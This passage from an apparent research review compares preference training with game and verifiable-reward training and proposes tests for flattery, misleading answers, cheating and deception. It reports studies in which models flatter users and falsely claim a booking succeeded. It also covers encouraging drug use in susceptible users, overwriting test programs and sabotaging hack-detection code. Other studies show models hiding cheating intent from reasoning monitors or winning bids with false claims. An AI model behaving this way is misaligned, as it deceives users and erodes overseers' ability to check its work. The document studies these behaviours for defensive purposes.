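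| Imitating human-written solutions | Reward model from step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the final-answer reward model | Same reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the step reward model | Same reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The policies in the first two rows gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the one trained only on final answers reached far more of its right answers by faulty reasoning. Checking final answers or game results can't detect this faulty reasoning.

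The step labels made little difference. Replacing the final-answer reward model with the step-trained one lowered the rate of flawed steps only from 4.4% to 3.5%, and the two raters of each solution disagreed enough that the 3.5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%. Most of the improvement came from starting with human-written solutions and from using a reward model of either kind. The reward model trained on final answers agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. In short arithmetic problems, checking the steps may be the easiest way to predict whether the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other data. Learning to judge steps from outcomes should be harder in a game of chance, because a well-played hand often loses.

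Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI continued this line of work in 2023 with harder competition problems, the source of the MATH-500 benchmark. But step labelling did not become the standard way to train reasoning. DeepSeek's 2025 method rewarded final answers without scoring the steps. The GSM8K results help explain this choice. Step labels added little to final accuracy and required people who could follow every line, which gets more expensive as problems get harder. Step scoring is now used mainly in methods where a language model does the checking, such as STRATAGEM, which uses GPT-4 to score game reasoning.

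### A reasoning trace with a preference reward

Most early RLHF trained models to answer at once, while training with verifiable rewards usually has them reason first. A comparison between the two therefore mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of the trace. Bhaskar and colleagues separated them with a method they call reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. The policy writes a trace $z$ and then an answer $y$, and the preference reward model scores only the answer:

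$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

For each of these models, they trained a matching one by ordinary RLHF, with the same prompts, reward model and algorithm but no planning trace. Most of the models were first trained to imitate about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though some base models skipped this stage. The answers included planning traces only for the group trained with traces. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing, instruction following and general knowledge, none of them in mathematics.

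| Starting model | No trace: before → after | Trace: before → after | Lead of the trace after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, after imitation | 28.3 → 40.5 | 31.2 → 42.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after imitation | 29.0 → 38.7 | 33.0 → 40.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after imitation | 36.2 → 45.1 | 37.8 → 48.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after imitation | 32.0 → 40.0 | 34.1 → 43.9 | 3.9 |
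| Llama-3.1-8B, no imitation | 3.4 → 25.4 | 1.4 → 28.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no imitation | 11.9 → 33.5 | 10.6 → 36.4 | 2.9 |

The trace helped in all six pairs, and on average it also helped with PPO and with direct training on preference pairs in nearly every setting. But preference training produced most of the gain even without a trace. In the first two rows, the trace's lead was larger before reinforcement learning than after, so its lead came from imitating Gemini. The last two rows are better evidence that a preference reward can teach useful planning, because there the trace hurt performance before reinforcement learning but improved it afterward.

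Three further tests make the result clearer:

- Asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before answering, without any training, lowered its average on three chat and writing tests from 39.2 to 20.7. A trace doesn't help automatically.
- When the reward model scored the trace as well as the answer, the first Llama model's average fell from 42.1 to 36.4. A model of people's taste in answers is apparently a poor judge of working notes.
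- Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus for the word "absolutely". After 70 updates it appeared in 96% of the answers from the model with a trace and 19% of those from the model without one. By 100 updates both were at about 95%, so the trace only made the policy faster at exploiting the flaw.

Language models graded the chat tests, so Bhaskar and colleagues also had people compare answers blind. People preferred the answers written after a reasoning trace on 31 of 50 prompts (62%), a lead small enough that chance could explain it.

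In mathematics, the preference reward did no obvious harm, but the trace did not clearly help. The released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.2 on MATH-500. Without the trace, imitating Gemini lowered this to 28.8, and preference training raised it to 50.6. With the trace, the score was 40.6 after imitation and 45.2 after preference training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 74.6 to 54.0 in one version and 62.6 in the other after imitation, and preference training brought both back only to about 65. On the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, all four final models scored below the released models they were built from.

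An experiment without a preference reward also suggests that imitation can cause losses that look like an alignment tax. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning on correct answers and the other by imitating a larger model's solutions. The reinforcement learning copy's average on four tests of conversation, instructions and facts rose from 45.7 to 53.2. The imitation copy's average fell to 21.1, although it had improved almost as much in mathematics. Researchers who measure a model only before and after its whole post-training can therefore mistake damage from the imitation stage for an effect of the preference reward.

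### Does the reward or the trace matter more?

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the two Llama models from the table's first row on mathematics problems with a fixed check, using the same settings. Together with the preference runs, this gives a small grid:

| Training after imitation | MATH-500: no trace | MATH-500: trace | WildBench: no trace | WildBench: trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 18.8 | −10.6 | −1.6 |
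| User requests, preference reward | 18.8 | 19.4 | 33.2 | 38.1 |
| Mathematics, fixed check | 21.5 | 24.7 | −7.4 | −1.8 |

On WildBench, which runs from −100 to 100, the choice of training data and reward changed the score by about 40 points, while the trace changed it by about 5. Training data and reward therefore matter far more than the trace for an assistant that answers everyday requests.

In mathematics the effects are smaller, and each reward's effect depends on whether the model has a trace. The preference reward added 5.8 points for the model without a trace but only 0.6 for the model with one. The fixed check added 8.5 points without a trace and 5.9 with one. The preference reward may have improved how the model without a trace laid out its answers, which the other model already did in its trace, while only the fixed check improved the mathematics in the trace. However, with 500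 questions, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and there was only one run of each kind.

The preference runs used user requests and the other runs used mathematics problems, so the grid can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompts. The 40-point difference may come from practising chat as much as from a preference reward.

The grid is still better evidence than the comparison with existing mathematics models, which Bhaskar and colleagues use to argue that skills from verifiable rewards don't carry over to chat. Three of the four models in that comparison had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, the kind of training that did so much damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment. In the grid, training on mathematics left the WildBench score roughly unchanged.

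### The state of direct comparisons

The main studies of game training compare it with imitation, mathematics or code, but none also trains the same starting model on a preference reward. The closest comparison is the grid above, which uses mathematics instead of games. Claims that game training improves reasoning more than human feedback therefore rest on comparing separate studies that used different models, prompts and benchmarks.

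A direct test would vary the reward while keeping the prompts fixed:

| Prompts | Fixed check | Preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Game positions | Who won | Which move and explanation people prefer |
| Mathematics problems | Whether the answer is right | Which solution people prefer |
| User requests | None for most requests | Which answer people prefer |

Comparing the two rewards within a row would isolate the effect of the reward, and comparing rows within a column would isolate the effect of the prompts. All five combinations should use the same number of generated tokens, and each needs a version with a reasoning trace, a version without one, and a control run with random rewards. The starting models should come from more than one family. They should also skip the imitation stage, or at least be scored before and after it. The preference runs should stop when ratings from fresh human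 judgements stop improving, because over-optimisation would otherwise make the preference reward look worse than it is.

Three runs of each kind would probably be enough. Liu and colleagues found that self-play scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the scores here vary as much, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a real gap of two points would be detectable. The tests should include newly generated problems, pass@k, calibration and, as Uesato and colleagues did, a human check for flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

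The game row would be the most informative. If the policy rewarded for winning improved in mathematics and the one rewarded for moves that people liked did not, the improvement would come from training on the game's result. If both improved equally, the improvement would come from practice at reasoning about positions, and a developer could choose between the rewards based on their cost and their effects on honesty.

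## Checking a preference-trained model for flattery and misleading answers

Preference training did much to make language models usable as assistants that follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and stay polite. Training on game results rewards none of these behaviors, because the result depends only on the moves.

The clearest evidence that InstructGPT follows instructions is still that contractors preferred a small version of it to the far larger GPT-3. The results on harmlessness were mixed. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when they asked for toxic text, its outputs were more toxic than GPT-3's because it had learned to follow instructions. Training a model to refuse requires separate labels. For Claude 2, Anthropic used people's judgements of helpfulness and a language model's judgements of harmlessness.

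In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) indirectly measure what such training achieves. They rewarded models for pleasing simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. Two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned to encourage those users, while chat models of similar size did so little or not at all. The chat models had also learned from example answers, so the comparison reflects their whole training, not just the preference stage.

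### Flattery in the data and in the model

People often like to be agreed with, so a model trained on their choices can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked factual questions with and without a hint, such as the user saying they thought a certain wrong answer was right but weren't sure. A wrong hint lowered accuracy by up to 27%. In another test the user replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

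To see whether human choices encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then fitted

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness helped an answer too.

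The preference reward model for Claude 2 made more serious errors. On 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Each flattering answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary flattery would probably outscore corrections less often.

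Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a biased reward makes matters worse. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with it. Let $M_a$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $M_c$ the same average over correcting ones, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Under the exact solution to the preference objective, the share of agreeing answers changes by

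$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_a-M_c)}{p\,M_a+(1-p)\,M_c}$$

Sycophancy rises exactly when $M_a$ is larger than $M_c$. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can determine which is larger. Suppose the policy agrees half the time and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.5, and the remaining tenth, which are unusually persuasive, score 3. Agreeing answers average 0.75, so the reward model seems to favour honesty. Agreement falls slightly, to 49%, with $\beta$ at 5, but rises to 56% with $\beta$ at 1 and to 85% with $\beta$ at 0.5. Developers should therefore read the highest-scoring answers as well as compare averages.

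OpenAI withdrew a public update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

### Newer measurements spread the blame

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the models had a final stage with verifiable rewards. Their scores, in per cent, were:

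| Test | Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer when the user objects | OLMo 3 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | OLMo 3 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | OLMo 3 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
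| | Tülu 3 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Across all three models, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but most of the sycophancy was present before that training. The stage with verifiable rewards raised five of the six scores in the table, three of them by less than two points. Checking answers against a fixed standard evidently doesn't remove flattery that a model has already learned.

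This doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a source of flattery, because larger models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace flattery the model picked up this way.

Sometimes a model should agree with a user because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid before counting agreement as a fault. It measured how often the preferred answer in a pair was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in public votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4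 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So a developer's choice of raters and instructions can matter more than the decision to use human feedback at all.

Inappropriate agreement also depends on the information a model has about the user. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised it by 6.97 points. A test without the profile or memory used in the real product will not detect this increase.

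### Wrong answers that look right

A model can mislead people without flattering them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, 35 evaluators saw a long story and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about the story was correct. This task used two reward models, one fitted to judgements of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

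| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers judged right (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The share of correct answers barely changed, but the trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

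Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest of its tests, a fixed check they chose to imitate how people check code. So an incomplete check can also teach a model to mislead. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators much less.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code. It cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and it never gave the reward models the stories. Without the stories, a reward model can only reward arguments that sound good. When the researchers repeated the general-reward experiment with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness.

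The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original error rates still measure how people respond to a policy whose reward did not depend on whether its answers were correct, but they are weak evidence about preference training in which the reward model can check the answer against its source. The same danger remains wherever raters lack the time or knowledge to check.

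### Users who reward bad advice

Companies can also train on feedback from their own users, such as a thumbs up. A user's messages often reveal a lot about the person who will rate the answer, whereas paid raters are usually anonymous to the model.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, the model acted as a therapist. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few, described in the prompt as gullible or dependent, rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage such habits in them while treating the others properly.

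A small minority is enough because the policy can tell the groups apart. If a share $w$ of users is susceptible, the average reward is

$$w\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{susceptible}]+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{others}]$$

The policy can maximise each term separately, so the most rewarding way to treat susceptible users doesn't depend on $w$. A smaller $w$ only gives training fewer chances to find that behaviour.

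The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total. This improved scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also had another model veto harmful conversations. The booking assistant then stopped lying about success but learned to talk users out of booking. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the therapy model trained with a user group that was 2% susceptible scored no worse than the original.

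To find out which models are most at risk, Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 chat models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three adapted versions of these settings, with half the users susceptible. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how much it exploited the user. The exploitation gap is the average score with susceptible users minus the average with the others. The table gives the gap's rank correlation with three properties of the models. A negative correlation means that models with more of the property had smaller gaps.

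| Setting | Size | General capability | Score on a sycophancy test (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 | −0.63 | +0.31 |
| General advice | +0.81 | +0.90 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 | −0.57 |

Larger models were safer as therapists and more exploitative in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general-advice setting step by step. They told the model that it was a therapist, stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. After all three changes, the correlation with model size approached the one for therapy. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but also to detect a user's validation-seeking tone more easily.

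Most of the seven safety benchmarks didn't predict the gap. The sycophancy test predicted it strongly only for general advice. Capability was a slightly better predictor there, so with 11 models the test result may partly reflect capability. The models' behaviour before training didn't predict the gap either. Three Qwen models all started with a gap of zero, but the one with 4 billion parameters ended up with a larger gap than the two smaller ones.

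A language model also simulated the users in this study, and its satisfaction scores agreed poorly with those of a second model. Real users may reward different things, although in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), sales pitches tuned on simulated customers won 56% of comparisons among real people. The correlations are better read as a reason to test each product in its own setting than as a rule about model size.

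### A test procedure

Run these tests after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after any later stage, so that a change can be traced to its source.

1. Ask questions with known answers in three versions: with no opinion from the user, with a hint towards a wrong answer and with a hint towards the right one. The last version catches a model that has learned to contradict everyone. Include any user profile that the product will supply.
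2. Show the answers from the no-opinion version to people who have limited time, access to the source material and no knowledge of which model wrote them. Record how often they approve, how often they are mistaken and how many wrong answers they accept.
3. Write pairs of requests in which a user wants something against their own interests, such as support for stopping a prescribed medicine. One user in each pair is open to advice and the other wants approval. Use the kinds of conversation that appeared in training, and report the two groups separately.

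Suppose a developer tests a model before and after preference training on 200 questions and 100 pairs of requests, with these invented results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no opinion stated | 60% | 62% |
| Right answers, wrong hint | 54% | 48% |
| Right answers, right hint | 66% | 76% |
| Answers that evaluators approve | 66% | 81% |
| Evaluators' error rate | 26% | 31% |
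| Wrong answers that evaluators approve | 40% | 66% |
| Harmful encouragement, users open to advice | 3% | 3% |
| Harmful encouragement, users who want approval | 4% | 21% |

Approval rose by 15 points, but accuracy rose by only 2. After training, evaluators approved 112 of the 124 right answers and 50 of the 76 wrong ones. They therefore misjudged 12 + 50 = 62 of the 200 answers, which gives the error rate of 31%. The harm from a wrong hint grew from 6 points to 14, and the benefit of a right hint also grew by 8 points, so the model now follows the user more and checks less.

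The last two rows should be reported separately. If 2% of real users want approval, the overall rate of harmful encouragement rises only from 3.02% to 3.36%. Detecting that change in a random sample would take roughly 40,000 conversations from each version of the model, while the 100 pairs show it clearly.

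## Checking a game-trained model for cheating and deception

Game training calls for different checks than training on human feedback, because a game scored by a program has no rater to flatter. The model might exploit a flaw in the program that runs the game, or learn to bluff because the rules reward it. If an audience picks the winner, the model might learn to write whatever wins votes, even if it is false.

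### Winning through a flaw in the program

A program that computes rewards can reward behavior its designer never intended, and Gupta and Joshi collected many examples. On one logic benchmark, models were supposed to infer a rule from examples, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model learned to list labels instead of finding the rule. In another experiment, a small model called Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

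A policy doesn't always find such a flaw. In a similar experiment with tests that the policy could overwrite, it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone in only two of eight runs. One run without cheating is therefore weak evidence that an environment is safe.

Gupta and Joshi also report a rule of thumb from experiments with planted flaws. The damage grew with the product of how often the untrained policy triggered the flaw and how much more reward it got when it did. Suppose a game program wrongly awards a win for any reply in capital letters. If 5% of the untrained policy's replies are in capitals, training initially pushes towards capitals 500 times as strongly as towards a trick that gets the same extra reward but appears in 0.01% of replies. It therefore makes sense for designers to look first for flaws that the untrained policy is likely to trigger.

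Small text games give a policy less to tamper with than coding tasks do, because the program takes only a move from each reply. But Li and colleagues checked their generated games mostly with random players and simple bots, which rarely reach the unusual positions that a trained policy might learn to reach. A flaw that affects 12 in 20,000 random playthroughs has only about a 3.5% chance of appearing in the 60 they used to compare two versions of a game.

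Self-play win rates don't reveal this kind of cheating, because both copies of the policy can learn the same trick. Liu and colleagues name reward hacking as a risk of their method and report no significant cases, but they don't describe a test designed to find it.

### When cheating spreads to other behavior

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They first taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as making a program exit with a success signal before the tests ran. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

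The model learned to cheat, and its behavior also got worse on tasks where cheating could not gain it any reward. It cooperated with fictional attackers and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but some misalignment remained in agentic tasks.

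Three remedies worked: stopping the cheating, using more varied prompts in the safety training, and inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that much of the harm came from the model learning to do something it treated as forbidden.

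These results are evidence about verifiable rewards in coding, not about board games. The researchers chose environments with known flaws and taught the model about the cheats beforehand. Someone training on tic-tac-toe does neither, and a policy that wins by legal moves has learned no cheating that could generalize. Still, the results are a reason to fix a flawed game before training continues, even if the flaw seems harmless.

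Punishing a model for writing about its shortcuts is a poor substitute for fixing the game. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so some of the apparent improvement in the traces was concealment. Similarly, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. With enough training, the model kept cheating and hid its intent.

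The same could happen in game training that scores the reasoning as well as the result, as STRATAGEM does. Giving low scores to traces that mention a trick would teach the policy to stop mentioning it. Traces can be unreliable even without this pressure, as with the chess models whose reasoning didn't match their moves.

### Why optimal poker includes bluffing

Some deception is good play. In Kuhn poker, after the first player passes, the second player can safely bet with a king because no card beats it. Betting with a queen gains nothing, since a jack will fold and a king will call. A jack loses any comparison of cards, so the second player can win with it only by bluffing, which means betting to make the opponent fold.

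Let $b$ be the share of jacks with which the second player bets. Suppose the first player holds a queen and now has to answer a bet. The deal made a king and a jack equally likely, so the chance that the bet is a bluff is $b/(1+b)$. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king. The two choices are equally good when

$$2\cdot\frac{b}{1+b}-2\cdot\frac{1}{1+b}=-1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b=\frac{1}{3}$$

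In optimal play, the second player bluffs with a jack one time in three. If the second player bluffs less often, the first player can fold every queen, and the second player wins nothing extra by betting a king. If the second player bluffs more often, the first player can call with every queen and profit from the bluffs.

When both players play optimally, the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player never bluffs with the jack but otherwise plays the same way, they lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to an opponent who adapts. In self-play the opponent adapts, so training pushes the policy towards bluffing.

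It is less clear whether the trained models learned this. Yuan and colleagues tested their Kuhn poker model against an opponent that plays the optimal strategy. This opponent calls just often enough that betting and passing with a jack earn the same on average, so the score doesn't show how often the model bluffs. The model's losses do show that it was still making mistakes. As second player it lost 0.103 chips per hand, compared with 0.141 before training.

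Liu and colleagues published a trace in which the model holds a jack and considers betting to exploit an opponent's "aggressive calling pattern". The bet would be a bluff, but the model's reason for it is wrong, because a bluff works only if the opponent folds.

### Does bluffing carry over to conversation?

Bluffing learned in a game may spread to other tasks less than cheating on a coding test does. A poker player who bets isn't making a statement about their card, and both players know that the rules allow bluffing. A model that answers a user's question falsely is making a statement, and the user hasn't agreed to rules that allow deception. Yuan and colleagues also tell the model in its prompts that it is playing Kuhn poker and should try to win, which resembles inoculation prompting. This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these models.

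Games played in ordinary language are closer to real conversation. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks on the negotiation game that Liao and colleagues later used. The networks first learned to imitate people, then were trained by reinforcement learning on their own scores in the game. Some of the agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so they could later concede it. The researchers had not programmed this tactic. The agents could do little except negotiate, so the experiment couldn't show whether the deception would spread to other conversations.

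In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used a hidden-role game based on Among Us, in which most players try to identify an impostor through discussion. They rewarded players for identifying the impostor and for sending messages that helped others do so, which worked much better than rewarding wins alone. A hidden-role game can reward informative messages as well as deception, depending on the player's role and how the designer assigns rewards.

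*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) measured the conflict between points and conduct more broadly. Its benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of 134 text adventure games whose choices are labelled for deception, harm and other misconduct. An agent trained to collect points behaved less ethically than one that chose at random. Prompting language models to act morally reduced the misconduct but also lowered their scores somewhat. The benchmark measures conduct inside stories that reward bad behavior, so these results don't show how an agent trained on the games would treat a user.

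Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring deception after self-play, though they treat deception as a skill. They tested their models on Truth and Deception, a game not used in training. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. Training on three games raised the 4-billion-parameter base model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 49.6% to 84.0%.

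Most of that jump probably has little to do with deceit. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe, where there is nothing to hide, won 79.9% of the time, and one trained only on Kuhn poker won 81.6%. An instruction-tuned model without game training already won 75.5%. The published rates also combine the two roles, so a model could win more often by getting better at spotting lies.

Yuan and colleagues placed their tic-tac-toe model in a debate where its role was to oppose the first speaker. In its trace, the model mentions trying to find a different answer and convince the judge, which the researchers present as a sign that it understands roles. The model was following instructions, since the debate system assigned that role. But a model that argues for an answer because of its assigned role may argue for a wrong one, and the trace alone doesn't show whether game training made this more likely.

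### When an audience decides who wins

Winning a sales contest or an election means being preferred, so the reward has features of both a game result and a preference score. El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models in three such contests. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

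For each item, a model wrote two messages. Then 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The simpler training method trained the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of both messages. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared the messages with the source material to look for problems.

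The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50 percentage points. The other columns give the share of messages with each problem before and after training.

| Contest and problem | Qwen: gain | Qwen: messages with the problem | Llama: gain | Llama: messages with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
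| Elections: disinformation | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages harmful behavior | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten shares rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Only Llama's share of disinformation on social media fell. El and Zou's abstract pairs some figures that should not be paired. For example, it reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. With the method that produced the sales gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% in relative terms.

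Most of these changes are also small in absolute terms. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 items per contest. If each item produced one message, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Detecting a change of that size reliably would take roughly 13,000 messages from each version of the model. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to explain by chance.

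Training can also make a model less truthful without helping it win. With the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose to 1.4%, its highest level, while its win rate barely changed.

The contest's design helps explain why truthfulness suffers. The simulated customers were given only the two pitches, not the product description, so a false claim carried no penalty. The flawed experiment by Wen and colleagues had the same weakness, because its reward model had no access to the story. An audience that could check claims against the source might reward accuracy instead.

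A model can also become more deceptive without any change to its parameters. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had six commercial and open models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule. GPT-4o played both the client, who chose between the bidders' public statements, and the auditor, who checked those statements against the private profiles.

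After a round of bidding, the agent reflected on what had happened and revised its written strategy. When the instructions allowed deception, one revision raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from 12% to 56%, and the number of false claims also rose. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents towards deceit, and that deceptive strategies carry over to new tasks better than honest ones.

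Even before any reflection, and with instructions that didn't mention deception, between 84% and 94% of single-round bids contained at least one falsehood. Reflection therefore made the agents better at winning with false claims, but didn't introduce them. One revision is also too few to show that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", as the paper describes it, because such a strategy would have to hold up against others over many rounds.

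Explicit permission to deceive didn't always help models win. In one pairing of models over several rounds, deception occurred in 62% of turns with permission and 36% without it, but the win rate was 66% with permission and 80% without. Frequent lying may have made the bids less convincing.

### What the game-training papers tested

Liu and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Li and colleagues report no test of honesty or safety after game training in their main results or appendices. The Web of Lies benchmark that Li and colleagues use is a logic puzzle about which characters are telling the truth, so it doesn't measure the model's own honesty. Yuan and colleagues' ethics statement mentions only that people could misuse more capable agents. The GlyphBench transfer tests by Creus Castanyer and colleagues cover reasoning problems, competition mathematics and software tasks, which measure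 ability rather than conduct.

There is therefore no direct evidence either way on whether training on small games makes a model less honest. The risk also depends on the starting model, since an instruction-tuned model has safety training it could lose and a base model has none. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues used a KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues did, but nobody has tested whether it preserved the model's earlier behavior.

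### Tests before and after game training

An instruction-tuned starting model is better where possible, because a change in a base model's honesty score may reflect only a change in how it formats answers.

1. **Replay the trained policy's games.** Run several thousand of them through an independently written version of each game and compare the results. Read the shortest wins and any that depend on unusual moves. This checks the positions that the policy actually reaches, which random players may miss.
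2. **Offer a chance to cheat.** Plant a flaw in a new game, such as a program that lets a player overwrite the opponent's mark although the written rules forbid it. Count how often the model uses it. Add a coding task in which the model can edit the tests, since that is where researchers have seen cheating spread.
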